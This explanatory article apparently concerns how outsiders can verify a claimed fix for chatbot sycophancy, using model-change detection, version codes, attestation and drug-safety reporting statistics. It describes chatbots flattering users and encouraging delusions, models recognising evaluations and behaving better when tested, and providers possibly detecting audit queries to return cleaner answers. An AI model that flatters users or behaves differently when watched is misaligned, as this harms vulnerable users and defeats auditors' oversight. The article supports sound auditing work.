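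Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights as a fixed reference. No such reference exists for ChatGPT, so an outsider has to collect answers from the old version before the change. The test needs only about 250 answers, few enough to collect by hand in the chat interface.

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. The test has a power of 77%, so it misses nearly one real change in four. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

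### Newer ways to detect a change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper alternative to Model Equality Testing in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It works on APIs that return the probability of each possible next token. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded those probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

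Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring about its API. However, they had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned probabilities.

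The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues doesn't need probabilities. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At minimum randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it switches between the two. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and the switching stops. The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method requires control over randomness, which ordinary chat interfaces don't offer.

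Detecting a change is harder when only some requests go to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also differ in their randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. In its experiments, once Model Equality Testing had been adjusted to tolerate these differences, it never detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. The paper's own test first adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, then counts individual answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. In 13 of 16 set-ups, it caught the 10% swap at least 69% of the time.

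One of the three failures was the case most like an unfinished rollout, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. API-TAIL caught none of the 10% swaps in answers of ordinary length and only 7% of the 25% swaps. API-TAIL also requires a copy of the genuine model's weights, so it cannot be used on ChatGPT or Claude.

Someone checking a claimed fix should not tolerate every change that API-TAIL tolerates. A new system prompt doesn't matter to a customer who wants to know whether a provider is running the genuine model, but it may be the fix itself when someone is checking whether flattery has fallen.

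### What a detected change shows about sycophancy

None of these methods measures sycophancy. An alarm means the output has changed, and the cause could be new training, a new system prompt or different hardware. In one case Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded text changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A bigger discrepancy doesn't reliably mean a more important change either. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the differences between their accuracy.

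These checks can also miss a change. If a company starts sending distressed users to a different model, the answer to the letter "x" will stay the same. Testers should therefore run Model Equality Testing on their sycophancy prompts as well as on neutral ones. This need not take much extra work, because they can reuse the answers already collected for grading.

These methods can show when a model changed. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot every week and detects no change in September, one on the day the company announces a fix, and no more until November. The researcher can reasonably pool the September answers as "before" and the October answers as "after", then use the sycophancy scores to judge whether the change was an improvement. If the tests detected a second change in mid-October, the researcher would need to split the "after" answers at that point. If they detected no change at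 all, the researcher should find out whether the update had reached the test accounts before concluding that the fix had failed.

### A batch number for chatbots

Drug regulators have a similar problem with vaccines and other biological medicines. Manufacturers make these from living cells or organisms, so two batches with the same brand name can differ in ways that matter. Each package therefore carries a batch number, and European law requires national authorities to take steps to identify both the brand and the batch when someone reports a suspected side effect. If the reports cluster in one batch, investigators can examine that batch. In 1955, American health officials traced cases of paralysis after polio vaccination to batches made by Cutter Laboratories that contained live virus.

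People who complained about ChatGPT in April 2025 could give a date and perhaps a screenshot, but not a version. A short code attached to every reply would identify the version, as a batch number does for a product. The code would have to be attached to replies rather than accounts because a router can switch models within a conversation. It should also change whenever the company alters the model, the system prompt, the routing rules, the filters or the settings. A company could generate it automatically as a cryptographic hash of all these parts, without revealing what they contain. This would have helped in January 2026, when OpenAI changed a setting by accident and nobody there would have thought to issue a new code by hand.

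Such a code would show that two replies came from different versions, but not how the versions differed. It might also change so often that few tests shared a code. Testers would need a change log to see which changes mattered. OpenAI publishes useful logs, but they are scattered. OpenAI announced the 3 October update in its notes on ChatGPT's models, but the API log that a developer would check had no matching entry.

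Archived snapshots would let testers go back to an old version, and OpenAI already offers some in its API. When it switched the name of a small audio model to a newer version in January 2026, it told developers how to keep using the October version. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one dated snapshot of GPT-4o from June to December 2025. But an API snapshot preserves the model without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or router. A company may also have good reason not to keep a harmful version open to everyone, but it could keep one available to approved auditors.

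All these records depend on the company's honesty. Cryptographic attestation would reduce that dependence. In one form, the company publishes a fingerprint of its model, then supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. The proof doesn't reveal the model's weights. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A faster option uses secure hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded, but outsiders then have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

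Both forms need the company's cooperation and can leave gaps. If the attestation covers the weights but not the system prompt, a company could change the prompt and every proof would remain valid. Attestation can also prove only which system answered, so a model certified as unchanged may be just as sycophantic as before.

### When the system recognises the test

A tester can have the right version and still see atypical behaviour. A model may detect that a prompt is a test, from its tidy wording or its resemblance to published benchmarks, and respond more carefully than it would to a real user. Training that rewards good behaviour on test-like prompts could cause this even if the company didn't intend it.

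In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real interactions and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real interaction, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Models spotted tests more easily in agent tasks than in ordinary chat, which is somewhat reassuring for people testing sycophancy. These models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. Being able to spot a test also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one.

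Test recognition matters most when it changes between versions. Suppose the old and new versions both flatter real users in 20% of replies but never flatter when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of the test prompts and the new one 50%, the measured rates will be 18% and 10%. The tester will report a 44% fall in sycophancy even though real users got no benefit.

The best protection is to use prompts from real conversations, with their typing errors, missing context and changes of subject. Public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain many, but companies may have trained on them, so messages donated by volunteers are better. Simulated users need particular care, because a model could learn to recognise them. In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues instructed the simulated user to write entirely in lower case and never end the conversation, a combination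 that could give it away. A tester can also put the same request to the chatbot in two forms, one like a benchmark question and one like a message from a real person. If the new version behaves much better only when the request looks like a benchmark question, its improvement on benchmarks probably overstates what users will get.

A company could also cheat by giving suspected auditors a better-behaved version, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. None of the studies described here caught a company doing this with a chatbot, but some tests would make it easy. For example, a provider could easily spot an hourly request consisting of the letter "x", store the old response and keep returning it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method whose queries avoid such recognisable patterns, although it too needs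 a genuine copy of the model to compare against.

For a closed product like ChatGPT, auditors can compare their results with those of volunteers. A few dozen ordinary users could each paste in a handful of the auditors' prompts, using the same subscription as the auditors and with memory and personal settings switched off. Model Equality Testing would show whether the two groups were getting detectably different answers. A difference would mean that the auditors' results might not apply to everyone else. It wouldn't prove cheating, since the volunteers might be in an A/B test or still waiting for an update.

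## Finding signals in user reports

Testers choose their prompts in advance, but users meet a chatbot in situations that no tester thought of, and some of them complain when it goes wrong. In medicine, spontaneous reporting systems have collected similar complaints for decades, and statisticians have developed ways to find patterns in them.

### How a report reaches the database

A man who develops a rash a week after starting a new tablet can report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) himself, or tell his doctor or the manufacturer. The doctor may pass the report on to the FDA, and the manufacturer is legally required to. Health professionals also have reporting duties for vaccines. Under international guidelines, a valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction, but not proof that the product caused the reaction.

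The FDA codes each event with a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that analysts can count "itchy red spots" and "skin eruption" together. Drug reports used to go into a database called FAERS and vaccine reports into one called VAERS, which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved the FAERS data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says AEMS replaces both databases. The FDA Group's *A Quick Explainer on FDA's Consolidated Adverse Events Reporting System* makes the weaker claim that the FDA will display VAERS data within AEMS.

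FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). A full report covers the patient's age and sex, every drug taken and why, the dates, the outcome and who reported it. Many reports are incomplete, and some are duplicates. Experts can assess a single report with the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions. These include whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the event, and whether the event stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again.

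Checking whether a problem recurs is easier with a chatbot than with a drug. A doctor may not want to give a patient a suspect drug twice, but an investigator with the transcript can rerun the conversation as often as necessary if the company still offers that version of the chatbot.

A useful chatbot report would contain the transcript, the complaint, a way to contact the reporter, and the model version, which users can't reliably supply from memory. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, paraphrases one user who thought that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that the versions after May were flattering. This is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account, although the user may have meant another release. Complaints also need a common vocabulary. Noshin and colleagues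 searched with 73 keywords because many people who complain of flattery or a "yes man" don't know the word "sycophancy".

### Disproportionality analysis

A drug may receive a thousand reports of headache only because it is popular and headaches are common. Disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. It starts by sorting every report in the database into one of four cells.

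| | Reports of the event | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis introduced in 2001, divides the event's share of reports about this product by its share of reports about the others:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Analysts commonly treat a pair as a signal if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value that high less than 5% of the time.

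The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*)

Here the usual threshold is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeds 1.

Both ratios are erratic when there are few reports. To deal with this, Bayesian methods compare the observed count, *a*, with the count that analysts would expect if product and event had nothing to do with each other:

expected = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

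Suppose analysts expect 0.05 reports of a pair and find one. The observed count is 20 times the expected count, but it rests on a single report. Bayesian methods assume at the outset that most pairs are unremarkable, and pull each ratio towards 1 unless there are enough reports to resist the pull. This is called shrinkage. A simple version adds a half to each number:

shrunken ratio = (observed + ½) / (expected + ½)

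One report against 0.05 expected has a raw ratio of 20. Shrinkage lowers it to 2.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 8.5, so it isn't a signal because the interval includes 1. Two hundred reports against 10 expected have the same raw ratio, but shrinkage lowers it only to 19.1, with an interval from about 16.5 to 21.8. One widely used method calculates the information component, which is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio, and flags a signal when its lower limit is above 0, equivalent to a ratio above 1. Another method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to set how strongly to shrink. Its users often require the lower 5% limit of the ratio to be at least 2.

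These thresholds can produce many false signals when analysts test many pairs. A database with 50 model versions and 100 kinds of complaint contains 5,000 pairs, and if 2.5% of them passed by chance, there would be 125 false signals. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) warns that the PRR and ROR are prone to this because they treat each pair separately. It also recommends reporting a signal's strength and uncertainty instead of just a yes or no. This is useful when checking a fix, because a PRR that fell from 2.1 to 1.9 would drop below the usual threshold even though almost nothing had changed.

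### A fix that halves the count and leaves the ratio at 3

In an invented example, the product is a model version and the event is sycophancy. In one period, a public database receives 400 reports about the version, 120 of them about sycophancy. The company then announces a fix, and over the next period of equal length the database receives 200 reports about the fixed version, 60 of them about sycophancy. The figures for other versions are the same in both periods.

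| Reports about | Sycophancy | Other problems | Total | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version before the fix | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% | 3 |
| The version after the fix | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% | 3 |
| Other versions | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10% | |

Before the fix, the PRR is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 3.6, and chi-squared is about 130, which is a clear signal. The ROR is 3.9. The expected count is 49.4, and with this many reports, shrinkage only moves the ratio of observed to expected from 2.43 to 2.41. After the fix, the PRR and ROR are unchanged. The company could correctly say that complaints about sycophancy had halved, and a critic could correctly reply that sycophancy was as prominent among the complaints as before. Neither of them would have shown whether the model flatters people less often.

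The count depends on how much people use the version, how often it is sycophantic, and how often they report it:

reports = conversations × prevalence × share reported

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AI incident counts mix up reporting, exposure and harm per use. Suppose a model drew 120 sycophancy reports over 40 million conversations before a fix, or 3 per million, and 60 reports after it. If half the users had left and the fixed version handled only 20 million conversations, the rate was still 3 per million. If it handled 40 million again, the rate fell to 1.5 per million. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the amount of use, which drug databases usually lack too. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* explains that these databases can't provide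 true incidence rates because nobody knows how many patients took each drug.

The rate of 1.5 reports per million conversations doesn't measure how common sycophancy is. If 5% of the 40 million conversations were sycophantic, there would be two million sycophantic conversations and only 60 reports, or about one report for every 33,000 sycophantic conversations.

The PRR doesn't need a denominator, because a change in use alone affects both kinds of complaint about a version in the same proportion. But it also depends on everything else people complain about. If the fixed version had half as much sycophancy and half as many other faults, the PRR would stay at 3. If a login failure brought in 400 extra complaints, sycophancy would make up 60 of 600 reports and the PRR would fall to 1, even though the model was just as sycophantic. A PRR of 1 could also mean that every version flatters people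 equally. Anyone using the PRR to check a fix should therefore publish all four cells of the table, and the amount of use if the company will disclose it.

### Who reports, who collects and who acts

Chatbots have no equivalent of FAERS. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes what an equivalent would need. In aggregated individual reporting, people report their own experiences with one named system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action.

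People other than users can also report problems. Dai and colleagues suggest that for ChatGPT they could include users' friends and relatives. Their reports would be valuable for a flaw like sycophancy, because someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may be very unlikely to complain about it.

If OpenAI ran the reporting system, it would know the date of every update and could repair the model itself, but it could also define the system's scope too narrowly or ignore what it found. A charity or government agency would be independent, but it would know little beyond the reports and would have to rely on publicity or legal pressure. An organisation that uses the product can also collect reports, as one hospital system did from clinicians who used an AI tool to write up appointments. The hospital system could give the developer feedback and change its own guidance to staff.

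Action should follow from a pattern of reports rather than any single one. In VAERS, an event that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine prompts further investigation. Dai and colleagues sketch a similar system for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI would collect transcripts and comments. If these showed widespread dangerous sycophancy, the company would restore the previous model and examine why its tests missed the problem. For a claimed fix, the administrator could announce beforehand what pattern of complaints would prompt new testing.

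A complaints system can process many reports and yield few lessons if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's data, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together.

They acknowledge that their proposal could also fail. People might not bother to report, or might flood the system to punish a company. Independent projects also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped gig workers check their pay, no longer exists. Companies may not respond, either. Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube recommended videos that people regretted watching, but YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm as a result.

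### Why AI incident databases do not do this job

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw mainly on news reports. They cover AI systems of every kind, so their entries seldom describe how a particular version of a model behaves. For example, one entry is about police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, and the entry doesn't include how often it failed. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms, so a chatbot that agrees a little too readily with millions of people will rarely make the news.

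Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The increase almost certainly comes from a few entries with very large estimates, so it is weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

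Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating trends in harm and exposure separately, and declining to answer when the evidence can't support even a rough figure. They would classify a successful fix to a growing product as "mitigating" because more people use the product while harm per use falls or stays level. They also warn against assuming that a lack of data means there was no harm.

Reporting laws won't fill the gap soon. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models and those who supply or deploy high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few large developers, and New York's will do the same from 2027. Neither law covers ordinary sycophancy. Bommasani and colleagues note that if a reporting system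 uncovered a problem, existing regulators might be able to act on it without new AI-specific powers.

### Finding the people a fix has missed

A fix can work for most users and fail for some. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to find such groups from reports alone, provided the administrator knows what share of all users each group makes up. It flags a group if

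group's share of reports > *β* × group's share of users

where the administrator chooses *β*, the degree of over-representation that matters. Some groups may simply complain more readily. If a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average user, its true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, a group that is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 25% more readily faces at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

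Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who ran an ordinary significance test after each one would eventually get a false alarm. One of the paper's solutions assigns an imaginary gambler to each group. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets that every new report will come from their group, at odds that yield no profit on average unless the group is over-represented by more than *β*. With 29 groups, the method flags a group when its gambler reaches $290. If the group isn't over-represented by more than *β*, the chance of ever reaching that sum is at most 1 in 290, however long the betting continues, so the chance of any false alarm across all 29 groups is at most 10%.

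Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With *β* set to 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Across three methods and three values of *β*, flagging this group took between 34 and 111 reports, and every alarm came by 20 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew to look at myocarditis.

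They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real lending data, to see what happens when many reports don't reflect the harm in question. The harm was the refusal of a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to income. With *β* at 1.2, when such people were the most likely to complain, the betting method needed an average of 638 reports, and the first group it flagged had 1.70 times the average risk. When people with the heaviest debts complained most, it needed 403 reports, and the flagged group had 1.65 times the average risk. In one run, with *β* at 1.6 and the most indebted people complaining most, a quicker, approximate method did much worse, flagging groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times that of everyone else.

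For a sycophancy fix, the groups might be people who use memory, people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, or speakers of a particular language. Suppose the heaviest users make up 5% of all users but send 20% of the sycophancy reports after the fix. Even if they report each occurrence twice as readily as other users, their risk is about twice the average. That would give testers a reason to examine this group, though it wouldn't prove that the fix had failed them, since their risk might have been four times the average before. Outsiders would have trouble getting the 5% figure, because only the company knows how many of its users talk for hours a day. VAERS analysts could get the equivalent vaccination figures from the government.

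### What three years of Reddit posts revealed

Until a proper reporting system exists, public complaints are the nearest substitute. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. A sparse autoencoder found recurring themes in the posts without a preset list of topics, and a language model labelled each post with the themes it contained.

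Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and posts about feeling attached to it, both began to rise steadily after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. There were 2,253 posts on therapy and 2,926 on attachment, with only 364 in both groups. The timing suggests the new model contributed to the rise, but Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. OpenAI also introduced other features, such as memory, around the same time.

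To find out how early someone could have noticed, the researchers built PuLSE, a monitoring method that processes posts in date order and raises an alert when a theme grows more than 5% above its earlier level. It limits false alarms in a similar way to the VAERS study. PuLSE would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made the model's behaviour a public issue.

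That date is a best case, because the researchers picked the therapy theme by hand, knowing it had turned out to matter. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it's unclear whether anyone would have thought it important. When they used the themes the method had learned by March 2023, it never raised an alert about therapy. A monitor for sycophancy would also have to keep up with new slang and new kinds of complaint.

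The most instructive week for judging fixes is 7 to 14 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Of 4,898 posts, 1,332 expressed hatred or frustration with a version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o, or complained of missing conversations. At least 406 of these, or 30.5%, involved therapy, companionship or a similar emotional tie. A usage study by Chatterji and others had found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. GPT-5 was less sycophantic in both OpenAI's and outside tests, but it drew many complaints, partly because people missed GPT-4o. An analyst who counted every angry post about the chatbot's personality as a report of harm would have concluded that the fix had made things worse.

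### What reports can show about a fix

User reports are good evidence that a flaw has survived. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the same forum, dated July to December 2025, a period mostly after GPT-5's launch. People were still complaining of sycophancy, and about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to suppress it, which users would hardly need if it had gone. Noshin and colleagues caution that such figures are estimates from word lists, not true prevalence. The sample also came from a search for sycophancy-related posts, so it can't show whether the subject was becoming more or less common on the forum.

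The same posts suggest how the flaw may have changed form. One user with health anxiety wrote that GPT-5 agreed with everything. When the user asked for statistics about illnesses, it supplied them without question and then offered more, which fed the anxiety. A flattery test would have missed this because the replies contained no gushing praise. The complaint is closer to GPT-5's readiness to accept users' premises on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Some users also missed the old behaviour. Noshin and colleagues classed about 10% of the discussions as positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% as negative. A fix can therefore draw complaints from people it has helped and from people it has harmed, and only the details of each report can distinguish them.

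User reports are therefore most useful as a source of tests. An outsider can turn the health-anxiety complaint into twenty varied prompts, run them on the old and new versions, and find out whether the behaviour is new, old or a one-off. How much a confirmed case proves depends on what the company claimed. One verified transcript from the fixed version disproves a claim that the flaw is gone, but it is consistent with a claim of a 69% reduction, since many such transcripts could still occur.

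A lack of reports is much weaker evidence. Suppose a fixed model still encourages delusions in 1,000 conversations a week, and people report one such conversation in 2,000. The database would receive one report every two weeks on average, and about 13% of months would have none. People also stop posting about things that no longer surprise them. Posts about programming became less common on r/ChatGPT over the three years, and Dai and colleagues think a likely reason is that using ChatGPT for code had become routine.

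## How reporting bias distorts the picture after a fix

When a company announces a fix, people may become more or less willing to complain, whether or not the chatbot has improved. Suppose a fix cuts the rate of sycophantic conversations by 60%, but news coverage triples the chance that someone who has one will report it. If usage stays the same, there will be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times as many complaints as before, a 20% rise even though the fix worked.

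The error can also favour the company. If the flaw stays just as common but people tire of complaining and become 60% less likely to report it, reports fall by 60% and the fix looks successful. Reporting bias is any gap between what people report and what happens caused by who reports, when and why. Drug safety researchers have measured several kinds of it.

### Most events go unreported

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study counted drug reactions using a more intensive method than the official reporting system, then checked how many had reached that system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. For specific serious reactions, the figure was 85%.

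A constant rate of under-reporting does little harm to a before-and-after comparison. If people report 6% of events both times, the ratio between the two counts is still right. But the lower the reporting rate, the more it can grow between the two counts. If people report half of all events, the rate can at most double, whereas from 6% it can rise more than sixteenfold. If they report one sycophantic conversation in 33,000, it can rise as much as 33,000-fold.

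Analysts can't take a correction factor from one kind of event and apply it to another. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions*, compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital records for the same types. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130% of the number of hospital episodes, depending on the type of reaction. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records used as the benchmark had also missed or miscoded some cases.

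### Do complaints fade by themselves?

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber found that British side-effect reports for a class of anti-inflammatory drugs rose for two years after approval and then dropped. Later writers turned this into a general rule, the Weber effect. If it held for chatbots, complaints about any new version would eventually fall even without a fix, and a company could take credit for the decline by announcing one just before it began.

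The rule has not held up well. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then stayed level for the next three years. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline showed a significant one. The researchers had no figures on drug use, so level counts could hide a falling rate of reports per patient. However, they cite an internal FDA study that accounted for use and didn't find the effect either.

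Weber's claim was narrower than the rule named after him. He thought that doctors had stopped reporting mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines of the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may have helped to produce the peak in reports. For a chatbot, it is reasonable to expect jokes about flattery to decline sooner than reports of encouraged delusions. An outsider can plot complaints after earlier releases that included no fix to see whether they fell just as fast.

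### What publicity does

On 21 May 2007, a medical journal published an analysis suggesting that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. Marchione reported for the Associated Press, in *Side effect reports triple after diabetes drug study*, that the FDA received five reports of heart attacks in the 35 days before publication and 90 in the 35 days after. The drug can't have become 18 times as dangerous in a month, and several experts thought that doctors had not reported many earlier cases because they hadn't suspected the drug.

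A drug switch in New Zealand is closer to a software update, because patients had no choice about it. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 people to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which officials described as pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted about six reports of adverse reactions a month before any news coverage. The average was 79 during four months in 2018 when television news carried patients' complaints, and about six in the month before and the three months after.

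The tablets did not change when the broadcasts began, so the coverage very probably caused the surge. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which expecting side effects causes people to feel them. Some patients may instead have reported symptoms they already had, and a count of reports can't distinguish between these explanations. Chatbot complaints are easier to check, because an investigator can read the transcript and judge whether the flattery was there.

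Not every official warning causes a surge. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied FDA alerts about 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, they also picked a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half after seven of the 43 real alerts and after seven of the sham ones. The sham dates are a clever control, but the study would have missed some surges. It excluded reactions with fewer than five reports in the quarter before the alert, and its comparison seems to leave out the quarter of the alert, when a brief surge would be largest. Most of the researchers also worked for a data firm that presumably had a commercial interest in showing that the FDA's reports are reliable.

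Publicity may also change the mix of complaints. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* (Rawson and Ross Terres, 2013) used prescription data to calculate reporting rates per patient. Total reports fell from 13.4 a month per 100,000 patients in the period up to October 2007 to 5.7 in the next three years, while heart-related reports barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.2. The heart-related share therefore rose from about 17% to 39%. A disproportionality analysis, which relies on such shares, could have suggested a growing heart problem even though the rate per patient was flat. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and both researchers worked for the drug's manufacturer.

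### Masking and duplicates

Disproportionality analysis compares one product with all the others, so a scandal about another product can hide a problem with this one. Suppose 60 of the 200 reports about a fixed chatbot concern sycophancy (30%), compared with 300 of 3,000 about its rivals (10%). The proportional reporting ratio is 3. A flattery scandal involving a rival then brings in 900 more sycophancy reports. The rivals' share rises to 1,200 of 3,900 (31%), and the ratio drops to just under 1, so the signal disappears even though the fixed chatbot has not changed.

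This effect, called masking, can be severe. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, looked for drugs linked to the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. As a check, they included 34 drugs with no plausible link, whose reporting odds ratios should have been near 1. All 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because a few notorious drugs accounted for so many reports. Removing those few drugs from the comparison raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A chatbot database would probably be more vulnerable, since a handful of products would supply nearly all the reports. Analysts can repeat the calculation without the dominant product, as Qi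 and colleagues did with drugs.

Duplicates also inflate counts. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (2025), Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,297 reports by hand and found that 901 (39%) belonged to sets describing the same event, so the reports outnumbered the events by about 41%. Across 12 safety reviews, the share ranged from 0 to 94%. This was a convenience sample, and other estimates are lower. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives 2.5% for the World Health Organization's database in the 2000s.

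Duplicates are hard to spot because people describe the same event differently. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven details, such as age, sex and suspected drug, and found that all seven matched in only 16% of the duplicate sets. Software that compared the written accounts wrongly matched 6% of unrelated pairs in a random mixture of reports, but 30% among reports from the same safety review, which resembled each other more.

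Duplicate complaints would be harder to identify when all the complaints concern the same flaw, as they would for a newly fixed chatbot. Exact transcripts would help identify a screenshot that fifty people had reposted. But if fifty people each typed in the same viral prompt, their transcripts might look almost identical and still record fifty separate failures.

### The people flattery works on

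People may enjoy sycophancy or never notice it, whereas a patient with a rash knows about it and wants it gone. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality than disapproving ones.

The Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues noticed sycophancy in several ways. Some recognised stock phrases of praise. Others knew the subject well enough to see that the praise was undeserved, compared the answer with another chatbot or a book, or caught ChatGPT reversing itself when they reworded a question. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad ideas, and it supported them all.

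Except for spotting stock phrases, these methods require knowledge of the subject or suspicion of the chatbot. Someone asking about a quarrel with their sister can't look up the answer, and someone who believes they have made a great discovery has little reason to test how the chatbot responds to a bad idea. Noshin and colleagues also found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirming replies. One user described people who drop the friends trying to help them because ChatGPT keeps telling them they are right. Such people are among the most affected and probably among the least likely to report it. The study can't show how many there are because it covers only people who noticed sycophancy and wrote about it.

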